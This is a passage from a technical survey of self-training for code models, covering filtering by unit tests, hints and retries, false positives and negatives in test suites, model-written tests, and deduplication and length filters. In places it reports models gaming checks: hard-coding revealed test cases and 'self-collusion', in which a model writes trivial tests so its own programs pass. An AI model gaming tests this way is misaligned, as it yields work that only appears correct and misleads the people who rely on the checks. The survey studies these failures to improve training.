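Suppose that without a hint the model reasons soundly on 5% of attempts and always gets the right answer when it does. On the other 95% its reasoning is faulty, but it reaches the right answer by luck 1% of the time. About 16% of the texts that pass the filter then contain faulty reasoning. If the prompt includes the answer, the model might reason soundly on 20% of attempts. But if it also copies the given answer in 90% of the attempts where its reasoning is faulty, faulty reasoning makes up 78% of what passes. The filter checks only the final answer,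 and with the hint, a correct answer is almost no evidence that the steps before it are sound.

Running a program gives some protection against answers copied from a hint, which checking a number does not. In the earlier task of finding the second-largest value, suppose the hint is that [4, 4, 1] should give 1. A filter for mathematics would accept any text that ends in 1, but a test filter also runs the program on other lists, where a program that always returns 1 will fail. This works only if the filter has tests that the hint did not reveal, such as NExT's hidden tests and the two MBPP tests that van der Vleuten withheld.

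If the hint is the reference solution, adding more tests does not help, because the model can copy the solution, which passes every test, and attach any explanation to it.

Execution does not check the rationale in any of these methods either. A model might write that sorting a list removes its duplicates and then produce a correct program that removes them explicitly. The pair passes, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce both the false claim and the correct program. On a new problem, the model writes its reasoning first, so the false claim could lead to a wrong program. NExT's filter has this weakness too, although human raters judged its rationales to be clearly better after training than before. NExT never shows the model a correct program, so the model cannot work backwards from one as it can in rationalization.

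### Falling back on the reference solution

Dr. Boot avoids invented reasoning by training on the reference solution itself. In the plain version, the model writes one program per problem and trains on it if it passes the tests. Otherwise it trains on the reference solution, so every problem supplies an example in every round, however hard it is.

In the repair version, the model first tries to fix its failed program, using a new prompt that contains the task, the program and a feedback message. If the repaired program passes, it becomes the target for that longer prompt. Otherwise, the reference solution does. The feedback is either a simple statement that the code is wrong or a detailed message with the error or, on MBPP, the expected and actual outputs. As in STaR, every round fine-tunes the original model, here CodeT5, a small model with 770 million parameters.

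Complete coverage means much less self-training. MBPP has 374 training problems. If the model solved them at about the 15% rate it reached on the test problems, people would have written about 318 of the 374 targets. The true number is probably lower, since the model had trained on solutions to these problems, but every problem it failed to solve still gets a reference solution instead of the model's own program.

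Human-written solutions may also be less effective targets. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 competition mathematics questions that their model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned the model on one human-written solution per question in one run, and on one of its own correct solutions per question in another. The model performed better after training on its own solutions. They suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it already tends to write. The comparison could not include questions that the model never solved, which have only human solutions.

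Van der Vleuten's test results for Dr. Boot are as follows. The first column uses greedy decoding and the other two use ten samples per problem.

| Training targets | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | APPS pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 15.1% | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| Own passing programs, otherwise reference solutions | 15.9% | 33.3% | 1.6% |
| The same, with one repair after a bare message | 18.5% | 35.1% | not run |
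| The same, with one repair after a detailed message | 18.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% |

The thesis reports relative gains, which are easy to misread as percentage points. Its "5.7% improvement" from plain bootstrapping is a rise from 15.07% to 15.93%, less than one percentage point. Its "16.3%" for adding repair is a rise from 15.93% to 18.53%, or 2.6 points. The thesis attributes the second gain to the detailed feedback, but 18.53% is the score of the models trained with the bare message. The relative gain with detailed feedback is 15.5%.

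The evidence for the plain version is weak. Its small lead on MBPP disappears at pass@10, and van der Vleuten acknowledges that selection favored it, since he picked the best of nine rounds on validation problems, while ordinary fine-tuning produced a single model per run. The gain from repair on MBPP is larger than the variation between the three models he trained for each method. It appears even when the model gets only one attempt at test time, so learning to correct programs seems to have improved the first attempts.

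On APPS, the repair version did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Van der Vleuten points to CodeT5's short context of 512 tokens. Many APPS descriptions alone exceed that limit, and he shortened long repair prompts by removing their beginning, so the model often had to learn the reference solution from a prompt made up mostly of wrong code. The scores were also very low overall. Ordinary fine-tuning gave him a pass@1 of 0.22%, while Le and colleagues reported 2.00% for the same pretrained model with a different training and sampling set-up. Differences of a few tenths of a point between his versions are therefore weak evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

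### Repair attempts against fresh samples

A repair requires the model to generate at least one more program, so it is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh sample. In Van der Vleuten's results on MBPP, one sample from the models trained with the bare message passed 13.5% of the time. Allowing one repair of each failure raised this to 18.8%, but drawing a second independent sample raised it to 19.9%. Out of every 100 failures, a repair rescued about six and a fresh sample about seven. A computer can also generate fresh samples all at once, while a repair has to wait for the first program to fail.

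Replacing the bare message with the detailed one barely changed pass@1 or pass@10 on MBPP either. Van der Vleuten cites a similar result by Chen and colleagues (2023), who prompted OpenAI's Codex model to correct its own MBPP programs without training it. Its score rose from 61.4% to 68.2% with a bare message and to 69.4% with the test results.

A hint's content may still matter, because in these comparisons even the bare message came with the failed program and a visible test, from which a capable model might infer the error. NExT's traces added 4 or 5 points on similar problems. Content should matter most when it supplies something the model cannot infer, such as a compiler error in a language it handles poorly.

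### Retrying until the tests pass

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) built training data for Julia, a language for scientific computing, and Ballerina, a language for network services that hardly appears in the text used to train language models. The model they wanted to improve, Qwen3-8B, solved only 4.4% of a set of basic Ballerina problems.

Their loop runs each program and, if it fails, returns the compiler error, the runtime error, or one failing test with its expected and actual outputs. The model tries again with this feedback in the prompt until a program passes every test or the model reaches a limit on attempts. Only the final passing program goes into the training set, paired with the original problem. This makes the procedure closer to STaR's rationalization than NExT or Dr. Boot is, because the model uses extra information to produce the program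 and then learns to write it without that information.

A retry loop can greatly raise coverage if the feedback works. If each fresh sample has a 0.1% chance of passing, six samples have a 0.6% chance of including a pass. If each retry after the first attempt succeeds 5% of the time, one attempt and five retries have a 23% chance. But each retry can reveal another expected output from the filter's tests. If there are few tests, the model could pass them by writing a program that handles each revealed case separately, as van der Vleuten's model did.

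A retry may also fix a different error from the one it seems to fix. In Samaraweera and colleagues' worked example, a Julia function that adds up the digits of a number fails all four tests, and the second attempt passes. They attribute the failure to negative numbers and modular arithmetic, but the first program's arithmetic gives the right result for three of the four inputs. The first program names its function `sum_digits`, while the tests printed with the second program call `sum_of_digits`. If the first program was run on the same tests, the wrong name alone would explain all four failures.

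Fewer than 1,000 examples per language went into fine-tuning. The scores below are pass@1 after fine-tuning alone, before a later stage of reinforcement learning.

| Problems | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic problems, Julia | 44.0% | 57.9% |
| Basic problems, Ballerina | 4.4% | 56.0% |
| Contest problems, Julia | 9% | 18.8% |
| Contest problems, Ballerina | 2.9% | 9.9% |

Samaraweera and colleagues give the starting score for basic Julia problems as 44.0% in one place and 28.3% in another, so the correct figure is uncertain. In their breakdown of errors, which uses the 44.0% figure, programs that did not compile fell from 45.9% to 0.6% after fine-tuning, while programs that ran but gave a wrong result rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. Fine-tuning taught the model to write valid Julia, but many programs that would previously have failed to compile now ran and failed the tests.

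Probably none of this is self-training. Samaraweera and colleagues describe a method in which Qwen3-8B writes and corrects its own programs. In their account of the experiments, however, Claude Code or OpenAI's OSS-120B, both much stronger, generates the candidates, depending on the problem's difficulty, and their list of costs includes payments for both. If the experiments were run that way, the gains come from distillation. They also conclude from their ablations that the feedback loop is essential, but those experiments vary the reinforcement-learning problems and whether the fine-tuning stage is included. None of them compares programs obtained through feedback with passing programs from the same number of fresh samples.

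## The unit-test filter and its errors

The same unit tests filter programs from fresh samples, hints and retries, so any mistake in the tests can let incorrect programs into the training data.

### Running a program and judging its output

The filter runs unchecked code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. The sandbox in *UnitCoder* (Ma, Shao et al., 2025) redirects risky operations such as creating or deleting directories.

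A time limit stops programs that would otherwise run forever, and in programming contests it is also part of the problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a problem from the contest site Codeforces that allows two seconds and 256 MB of memory. A time limit excludes slow methods only if at least one test has an input large enough to make them exceed it.

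The tests supply inputs either by calling a named function or by feeding text to the program through standard input. In the training half of APPS, van der Vleuten counted 3,062 function-call problems and 1,938 standard-input problems. In the test half, the counts are 38 and 4,962. A model that learns from passing samples on the training half therefore does much of its training in a format that the test half rarely uses.

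Finally, the filter compares the program's output with the expected one. Comparing character by character is simple but often too strict. The Codeforces problem accepts "YES" in any mix of upper and lower case, so an exact comparison would reject a correct program that prints "Yes". Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so decimal results need some tolerance.

### Which tests a program has to pass

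The strictest rule requires a program to pass every test. A looser rule sets a minimum share of tests. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a looser rule when it trained a model to score programs, using pairs of programs for the same problem. The better program in each pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points higher than the other's. For reinforcement learning, *ACECODER* rewarded only programs that passed every test.

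| Rule for keeping a program | Published use | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | ReST-EM, NExT | One faulty test rejects every correct program |
| Passes the public tests | Li and colleagues, to choose contest entries, not training data | Accepts programs that work only on inputs like the examples |
| Passes a random subset of the tests | None among the methods described so far | Misses bugs that only the other tests reveal |
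| Passes a minimum share of the tests | Zeng and colleagues, to train a scoring model | Accepts programs that fail on rare cases |
| Passes tests written by a model | Ma and colleagues | Relies on expected outputs that may be wrong |
| Runs without an error | None among the methods described so far | Accepts almost anything that runs |

In the earlier example of finding the second-largest value, the last rule would have kept seven of the eight programs, although only two were correct. Requiring a minimum share of passed tests can keep a correct program despite a faulty test or two, but it can also keep a program that always fails on one kind of input. Suppose that problem had 20 tests, three of them with a negative answer. The program that starts its variables at zero would fail those three and pass the other 17, or 85%, so an 80% rule would keep it.

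### How many of the kept programs are correct

Let p be the probability that a sample is truly correct, and f the probability that a wrong program passes the tests. Suppose for now that correct programs always pass. Out of N samples, pN are correct and pass, while (1 − p)fN are wrong and pass. The share of passing samples that are correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Tests with the same error rate can produce almost clean training data on an easy problem and data that is about half wrong on a hard one. Suppose all correct programs pass the tests, and so does a fraction f = 0.05 of incorrect ones. If the model writes a correct program with probability p = 0.6, then 0.6/0.62, or 97%, of the passing programs are correct. If p is 0.05, the share falls to 0.05/0.0975, or 51%.

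| True success rate p | Correct share at f = 0.20 | At f = 0.05 | At f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

If correct programs always pass the tests, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, where f is the fraction of incorrect programs that pass. When f is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 20. For a problem where only a fraction p = 0.05 of the model's programs are correct, the odds start at 1 to 19, so a pass only brings them to about even.

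A cap on programs per problem, like the ten that ReST-EM allows, further concentrates the errors in hard problems. With 64 samples and f = 0.05, the easy problem yields about 40 passing programs, and the ten that enter the training set include 0.3 wrong ones on average. The hard problem yields only about six passing programs, so all of them enter the training set, and about three are wrong.

A problem that the model cannot solve may still supply training data. If each of 64 wrong programs independently has a 5% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 96%. The loop then counts the problem as covered, although every program it adds to the training data for that problem is wrong.

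A single value of f also hides differences between problems. An average of 0.05 could mean that f is 0.5 for a tenth of the problems and zero for the rest. If 5% of the programs sampled for that tenth were correct, under 10% of the ones that passed the tests would be correct.

### Why more tests help, and which ones

A test catches a bug only if the test's input triggers the bug. Suppose 90% of wrong programs have an obvious bug that shows up on 60% of inputs, and the other 10% have a subtle bug that shows up on 1%. With randomly chosen inputs, f falls as follows.

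| Number of tests | Gross bugs that pass | Subtle bugs that pass | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 97% | 15.5% |
| 20 | almost none | 82% | 8.2% |
| 100 | almost none | 37% | 3.7% |

The first few tests catch the obvious bugs, but adding more tests catches the rest slowly. Well-chosen inputs catch them faster. For example, a single list of negative numbers exposes the program that starts its variables at zero.

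*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to find such inputs. The study sampled eight attempts from a base model at each task in SWE-Gym, a training set in which a model edits existing projects, and collected the distinct edits that passed the tests. Language models from two families then judged each edit without seeing the tests or the reference solution, and a reported error counted only if a counterexample confirmed it. A counterexample became a new test if the reference solution and every edit not judged wrong passed it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. The judgments are not fully reliable. When two authors examined 15 of the reported false positives, one agreed that the edit was incorrect in 10 cases and the other in 12.

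### Measured false positives

Li and colleagues found that in earlier datasets 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all tests were wrong. They added generated tests to their own dataset, CodeContests, and brought the figure down to 4%. These percentages are shares of passing programs, so they depend on how often the model writes correct programs as well as how often wrong programs pass. A weak model would produce a higher percentage than a strong one on the same tests.

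The EvalPlus project, which Liu and colleagues began in 2023, made a similar correction to HumanEval and MBPP. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it raised the average number of tests per MBPP problem from 3.1 to 105.4. Zeng and colleagues report average scores over 64 samples per problem, with and without the extra tests. From these scores one can estimate f and the share of passing programs that are wrong, by treating the larger set of tests as the truth.

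| Model and benchmark | Passes original tests | Passes extra tests too | Wrong share of passing programs | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 37.1% | 30.8% | 17% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 61.7% | 54.9% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 80.1% | 7% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B, MBPP | 45.1% | 38.0% | 16% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 64.5% | 54.5% | 16% | 22% |
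| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | 77.9% | 65.6% | 16% | 36% |

The implied f more than triples from the weakest model to the strongest, probably because a stronger model makes fewer gross mistakes, so more of its remaining errors are subtle ones that about three tests miss. On HumanEval, its higher success rate outweighs this effect and the wrong share falls, but on MBPP the two effects cancel and the wrong share stays at 16%. A test suite that was good enough for one model may therefore miss too many of its successor's errors.

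Some of these "wrong" programs are probably correct, because the extra tests contain errors too. Zhang examined this in a reinforcement-learning experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems. Training runs that used the original tests as the reward rewarded 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang confirmed bugs in 47.6% of them, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The figures for two other small models were 45% and 63%. If the same held for the table above, the true rates would be about half those shown.

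The errors were also predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with higher counts tended to produce more false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers can therefore find most of the weak test suites in advance, using far fewer samples than a round of training needs.

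Tests for edits to whole projects also accept wrong solutions. An audit by Rajan (2026), which Zhang cites, found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution.

### False positives over several rounds

Each round runs the same tests on a given program, so an incorrect program that passes once usually keeps passing and keeps its weight relative to the correct programs. Zhang contrasts these persistent errors with random ones, and cites work in which reinforcement learning performed almost as well with random errors in up to 15% of verdicts.

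For the hard problem with p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, false positives make up 4.75% of the model's samples at the start. If the same wrong programs pass every time, that share rises to 49% after a perfect fit to the passing samples. Further rounds of perfect fitting would leave it unchanged.

Real rounds are not exact, and several things could raise the wrong share further:

- Sampling at a low temperature favors whichever program is already more common. Suppose a wrong and a correct program differ in one token, and the model prefers the wrong one 60% to 40%. If it is sampled at temperature 0.7 and fitted perfectly each time, the wrong program's share reaches 64% after one round and 77% after three.
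- Small samples add luck. If half of a problem's passing programs are wrong and four enter the training set, all four are wrong one time in sixteen. A model that fitted those four perfectly would never write the correct program again.
- A bad habit can spread. A model that learns to start a running maximum at zero may do so on other problems, and will keep doing so wherever the tests lack negative numbers.

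Starting each round from the base model, as ReST-EM does, doesn't prevent these effects, because the fine-tuned model still generates the next training set. The first effect can also favor the correct program if that program is the more common one.

The best evidence so far shows no growth in the share of false positives during training. In Zhang's experiment, the share stayed flat from the first steps through step 400 for two models and fell for the third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes instead of teaching new ones. On new problems, models trained on weak tests scored within a fraction of a point of those trained on strong tests. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiment used reinforcement learning, which draws fresh samples at every step, so the result may not carry over to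 larger models or to repeated fine-tuning.

### Correct programs that fail

The extra tests that cut false positives in CodeContests also caused some correct programs to be rejected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that some CodeContests problems allow several correct outputs for the same input, but the tests accept only one. Many of the test inputs are altered copies of the original ones, and some of these are malformed, so correct programs can produce different outputs for them.

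Van der Vleuten ran the first reference solution for each APPS training problem. It passed the hidden tests for 93.3% of problems but the example tests from the problem description for only 61.3%. For some problems, no program could pass the example tests. If correct samples behaved like the reference solutions, a filter that required programs to pass the example tests would lose more than a third of the problems, and drawing more samples would not recover them.

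Tests from real software projects also reject correct work because developers wrote them to check one particular change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

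In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to show Python type hints in diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task description did. One description reports a single missing result in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three issues.

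OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents with a final human judgment found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tasks had tests that check too little, which can cause false positives. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post, mentions another audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

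Both benchmarks are for evaluation, but training tasks drawn from project histories are likely to have similar flaws. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* released 1,087 SWE-Gym tasks, including 184 whose descriptions it had repaired.

False negatives also make the surviving data worse. If the tests reject a fraction g of correct programs, the correct share becomes

p(1 − g) / (p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f).

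For the hard problem with p and f both at 0.05, rejecting half of the correct programs lowers the share from 51% to 34%.

An overly strict test can also reward memorization over skill. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. A training filter based on such tests would keep this solution and discard equally good ones that did not use the name.

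### Tests written by a model

Most programming tasks come without tests, so a model often writes them. It has to invent an input and predict the correct output. A wrong prediction produces a test that rejects correct programs.

Ma and colleagues began with Python functions from public code. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a test for each function. If the function failed, another model used the error messages to edit it until it passed or hit the limit on attempts. A final step added comments and tidied the style. The method produced over 500,000 programs for training smaller models, so it is closer to distillation than to self-training.

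The test writer's tests for known-correct solutions had an accuracy of 80.4% on HumanEval and 84.2% on MBPP. A wrong test does extra harm in this procedure because the second model may edit a correct function until it gives the wrong answer. A faulty function may also pass, because a test writer that has read it may treat its output as the expected one. The tests ran more than 90% of the code, but running a line doesn't show that its result is right. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) points out that a test with no comparison cannot reject anything.

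When a program has to pass every test, each added test raises the chance that at least one of them is wrong. If each test has an 80% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all five tests in a set are correct only 33% of the time. Model-written tests therefore need their own check.

The most direct way to check a generated test is to run it on a reference solution. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this and replaces a wrong expected output with the one the reference solution returns. Without this check, most of the tests from its small models would be unusable. Before training, the models, which have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrote correct tests only 18% to 28% of the time on a separate benchmark. Reference solutions can be wrong too. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) tried to build tests for 32,500 contest problems that came with supposedly correct programs, but for 6.62%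 of the problems, every supplied program turned out to be wrong.

When a question has no reference solution, a stronger model can write one. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 124,000 coding questions and propose about 20 tests for it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote one program per question. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, which left 87,000 questions with about 16 tests each. A scoring model trained with the cleaned tests picked better programs than one trained with the original tests, raising the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 45.2% to 47.7% and that of a stronger Qwen model by one point. But if the reference program has a bug, this check deletes the tests that would have revealed it. The check also brings in knowledge from a stronger model, even when the model in training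 writes all the programs itself.

The third check, agreement, runs many sampled programs on an input and takes the most common output as correct. This fails when the model tends to make the same mistake. Of the eight programs in the earlier example, four return 4 on the list [4, 4, 1], three return 1, which is correct, and one does not run. Agreement would therefore set the expected output to 4. It gives the correct outputs for the other two lists, but the resulting tests would still accept the three programs that misread the task and reject the two correct ones.

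### When one model writes both the programs and the tests

A model that omits the handling of negative numbers from a program may also omit them from the tests it writes. Its tests then miss its own bugs more often than independent tests would. Training can make this worse. Wang and colleagues describe "self-collusion" in reinforcement learning, in which a model that has access to its program while writing the tests learns to write trivial ones because the reward for passing outweighs the penalty for weak testing.

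Fine-tuning on passing pairs of programs and tests has a similar weakness even without such a reward. More programs pass an easy test, so it appears in more of the filtered pairs, and the model learns to write more tests like it. Haluptzok and colleagues' puzzle loop was vulnerable to this, since a check could be too easy even though it defined the puzzle and so could not be wrong.

The usual safeguard is to hide the program from the model while it writes the tests, but the tests then tend to be general and miss bugs specific to that program. Wang and colleagues instead trained two models against each other. One writes programs and earns more reward when they pass more tests. The other sees those programs and writes tests, with half its reward for writing valid tests and half for making the programs fail. Rewarding only validity made the tests trivial, and rewarding only failures made training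 unstable. The system also stores the tests that earlier programs failed and reruns them later, so that old bugs don't return unnoticed.

One program was supposed to find all distinct sets of three numbers with a given property. It mishandled repeated sets but still passed the human-written tests and the tests that the test-writing model produced before training. After training, the model exposed the bug with lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

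The source of the tests had a modest effect on overall scores. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 56.2% with human-written tests, 55.9% when one model wrote both programs and tests, and 57.0% with two opposing models. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 70.4%, 70.4% and 70.7%. The single-model version hid the program from the model while it wrote tests, so these figures do not measure the damage self-collusion would cause.

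Training a model to write better tests can lower f, but perhaps not enough for hard problems. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote checks that rejected 87.4% of wrong repairs, up from 73.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to a drop in f from 27% to 12.6%. If 5% of repairs were correct, then even if the checks accepted all of those, only 29% of the accepted repairs would be correct.

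## Filters applied after the tests

Even with perfect tests, the passing samples make an unbalanced training set. Most of them solve easy problems, many are near copies of each other, and some are too long to train on. Developers therefore often discard some passing samples before fine-tuning and remove some problems altogether.

### Limiting the number of programs per problem

Suppose a model writes 64 programs for each of two problems, and 80% pass on the easy problem but only 5% on the hard one. About 51 programs pass for the easy problem and 3 for the hard one, so the easy problem supplies 17 times as many training examples. A cap of ten passing programs per problem changes the counts to 10 and 3, a ratio of about 3 to 1. A cap of two would give both problems equal weight but would keep only 4 of the 54 passing programs.

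Capping the number of passing programs kept per problem also gives more weight to hard problems, where wrong programs make up more of the passing samples. If 80% of the programs for an easy problem and 5% of those for a hard one are correct, and 5% of wrong programs pass the tests, a cap of ten raises the share of wrong programs in the training set from about 6% to nearly 20%.

ReST-EM keeps at most ten passing samples per problem, and NExT keeps at most three. The ReST-EM paper reports no experiments with other values, so its choice of ten is based on convention.

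More direct evidence comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), where a 7-billion-parameter model made 30 attempts at each of 230 tasks that involve editing existing projects. Fine-tuning on at most two successful attempts per task was faster and worked slightly better than fine-tuning on all of them. A cap of one may be too strict, though. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 491 successful attempts at 294 tasks. Training on all 491 worked better than training on one per task, probably because it used more data.

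In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 solutions by stronger models, arranged in two ways. The results seem at first to favor a cap of one.

| Training set | LiveCodeBench average | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 problems, 8 solutions each | 52.5% | 82.0% | 27.7% |
| 200,000 problems, 1 solution each | 60.3% | 96.8% | 37.8% |

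New problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. This is a reason to collect more problems, but it doesn't justify discarding passing programs, because a self-training loop usually has a fixed set of problems and discarding solutions doesn't add to it.

Another way to restore the balance is to add examples for hard problems rather than remove examples for easy ones. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that increases the proportion of successful samples for harder questions. This keeps more data, but generating the extra samples takes more compute, and repeating the few existing ones instead would make the model more likely to memorize them.

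### Removing duplicates

The programs that pass the tests for a problem may all be copies of the same program. The number that a filter removes depends on how a copy is defined.

| Comparison | Treats as the same | Treats as different |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Identical programs | Programs that differ only in a comment or a blank line |
| Syntax tree | Programs that differ only in spacing or comments | Programs that compute a + b and b + a |
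| Approach | Programs that take the same steps in different words | Sorting a list and going through it once |

A syntax tree shows how a program's statements and expressions are nested, and Python builds one before running any code. The tree leaves out spacing and comments but keeps variable names, so a filter meant to ignore those names has to replace them with standard ones.

Deduplication changes the training objective as well as the amount of data. In the earlier example, program A made up 60% of the passing samples and program B 40%. With only one copy of each in the training set, fine-tuning trains the model to produce them equally often. Deduplication increases the share of rare programs, whether they are correct or wrong. If 38 of 40 passing samples are copies of two correct programs and the other two are different wrong programs, deduplication raises the share of wrong programs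 from 5% to 50%.

The order of deduplication and the cap also matters. Suppose 45 of 51 passing programs are identical and the other six are all different. Removing duplicates first leaves seven programs, all within a cap of ten. Choosing ten at random first gives about nine copies of the common program and one other, so about two programs remain after deduplication.

*Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (Ni, Inala and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author as NExT, identified duplicate programs by comparing syntax trees. Its models wrote short Python programs, without loops or branches, to solve mathematics problems. Each time a problem came up in training, the model wrote one new program for it. If the program gave the right answer and was not a duplicate, it joined a stored set that began with the reference solution,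 and the model trained on the whole set.

Comparing syntax trees does not catch programs padded with useless lines such as `x = x * 1.0`. Ni and colleagues therefore also limited the number of lines, based on the reference solution. Without these filters, each padded version would enter the set as a new solution, and the model would learn to write padding. They report that performance fell greatly in preliminary experiments when they left such variants in, but they give no figures.

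Many of the remaining programs still differed only slightly from the reference solution, for instance by swapping the two sides of an addition. Others calculated the answer in a new way. One problem is to find how much oil a bicycle needs if each wheel takes 10 ml and the rest takes 5 ml. The reference solution multiplies 10 by 2 and adds 5, while the model's program adds 10 and 5 and then another 10.

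Ni and colleagues also tested how much weight to give each stored program. The scores below are for a 125-million-parameter model on school mathematics problems.

| Training targets | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution only | 7.4% | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| Stored programs, weighted by the model's own probabilities | 6.9% | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| Stored programs, weighted equally | 7.6% | 16.5% | 32.3% |

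Equal weights kept the model's programs varied, which helped when it had many attempts but hardly affected its success on the first. Part of the gain at pass@100 comes from avoiding overfitting. A model trained only on reference solutions reached an equally high pass@100 early in training, but its score then fell as it overfitted to the single solution for each problem.

The same system learned from the correct beginnings of failed programs. It ran each failed program line by line and kept the longest beginning whose variable values matched those at some point in a known solution. This raised pass@100 from 32.3% to 35.0%. Comparing values ignores variable names, so it could also help identify programs that take the same approach. Ni and colleagues suggest extending the method to ordinary programs by treating each loop or branch as a single step.

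### What deduplication gains

RFT works with written solutions to mathematics problems and comes closer to comparing approaches. Yuan and colleagues extracted the list of equations from each correct solution and kept one solution per distinct list. For a question about someone who earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes, the filter keeps both a solution that first works out the pay per minute and one that first converts 50 minutes to a fraction of an hour. When several solutions shared a list, they chose the one whose wording differed most from the others they had kept. They counted 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different because they wanted the model to learn that the order can change.

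In 100 attempts per question, LLaMA-7B wrote an average of 53 correct solutions, but these contained only about five distinct lists of equations. LLaMA-33B averaged 89 correct solutions but fewer than three distinct lists, apparently because it had memorized the human-written solutions. Yuan and colleagues also trained four models on all the correct solutions, which allows a direct test of the filter.

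| Model | All correct solutions, about 400,000 | Distinct solutions, about 47,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.6% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 53.7% | 54.8% |

Deduplication raised accuracy for three of the four models, by up to 2.2 points, and lowered it for the other by 1.9 points. Yuan and colleagues give no error margins, so differences this small could be due to chance. The clearer benefit was a training set about one-eighth the size that gave similar accuracy.

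Discarding solutions at random is less reliable than removing duplicates. LLaMA-7B scored 38.3% when trained on a random set of about 25,000 solutions, and 41.6% when trained on a set of 22,000 that included only distinct model-written solutions. But with a random set of around 50,000, it reached 41.1%, almost the same as with the deduplicated set. These results support deduplication in school mathematics, though they are only suggestive for ordinary programs, where two solutions can differ in many more ways.

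### Two kinds of length rule

Some length limits are technical. A model can process only a certain number of tokens at once, its context window, and developers may set a lower limit for training to save memory. These limits rarely affect short programs, but they matter when the sample includes long reasoning or the full record of an agent's work. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, reports that about 35% of the agents' runs exceeded its 32,768-token limit.

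Dropping the longest samples can undo part of what a cap achieves, because samples for hard problems tend to be longer. If 10% of the passing samples for the earlier easy problem and 60% of those for the hard one are too long, the expected counts fall from 51 and 3 to about 46 and 1. Truncating the samples instead would keep them in the training set but cut off the end, which usually contains the final program. The test results would then no longer apply, because the tests were run on the complete samples.

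Other length rules, such as the line limit that Ni and colleagues used, favor short solutions even when longer ones would fit. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* chose the runs with the fewest model responses when a task had more successful runs than its cap allowed. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) includes a comparison method that keeps only the shortest successful run for each task.

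A preference for short programs removes padding, repeated work and programs that list a separate answer for each test. But it also removes comments and code that handles unusual inputs. If no test contains an empty list, code that handles one makes a program longer without helping it pass, so the filter will favor a program without that code.

The evidence for choosing the shortest sample is weak. SWE-Gym tested a cap of two but also selected runs with fewer responses, so its test cannot separate the effect of the cap from the effect of length.

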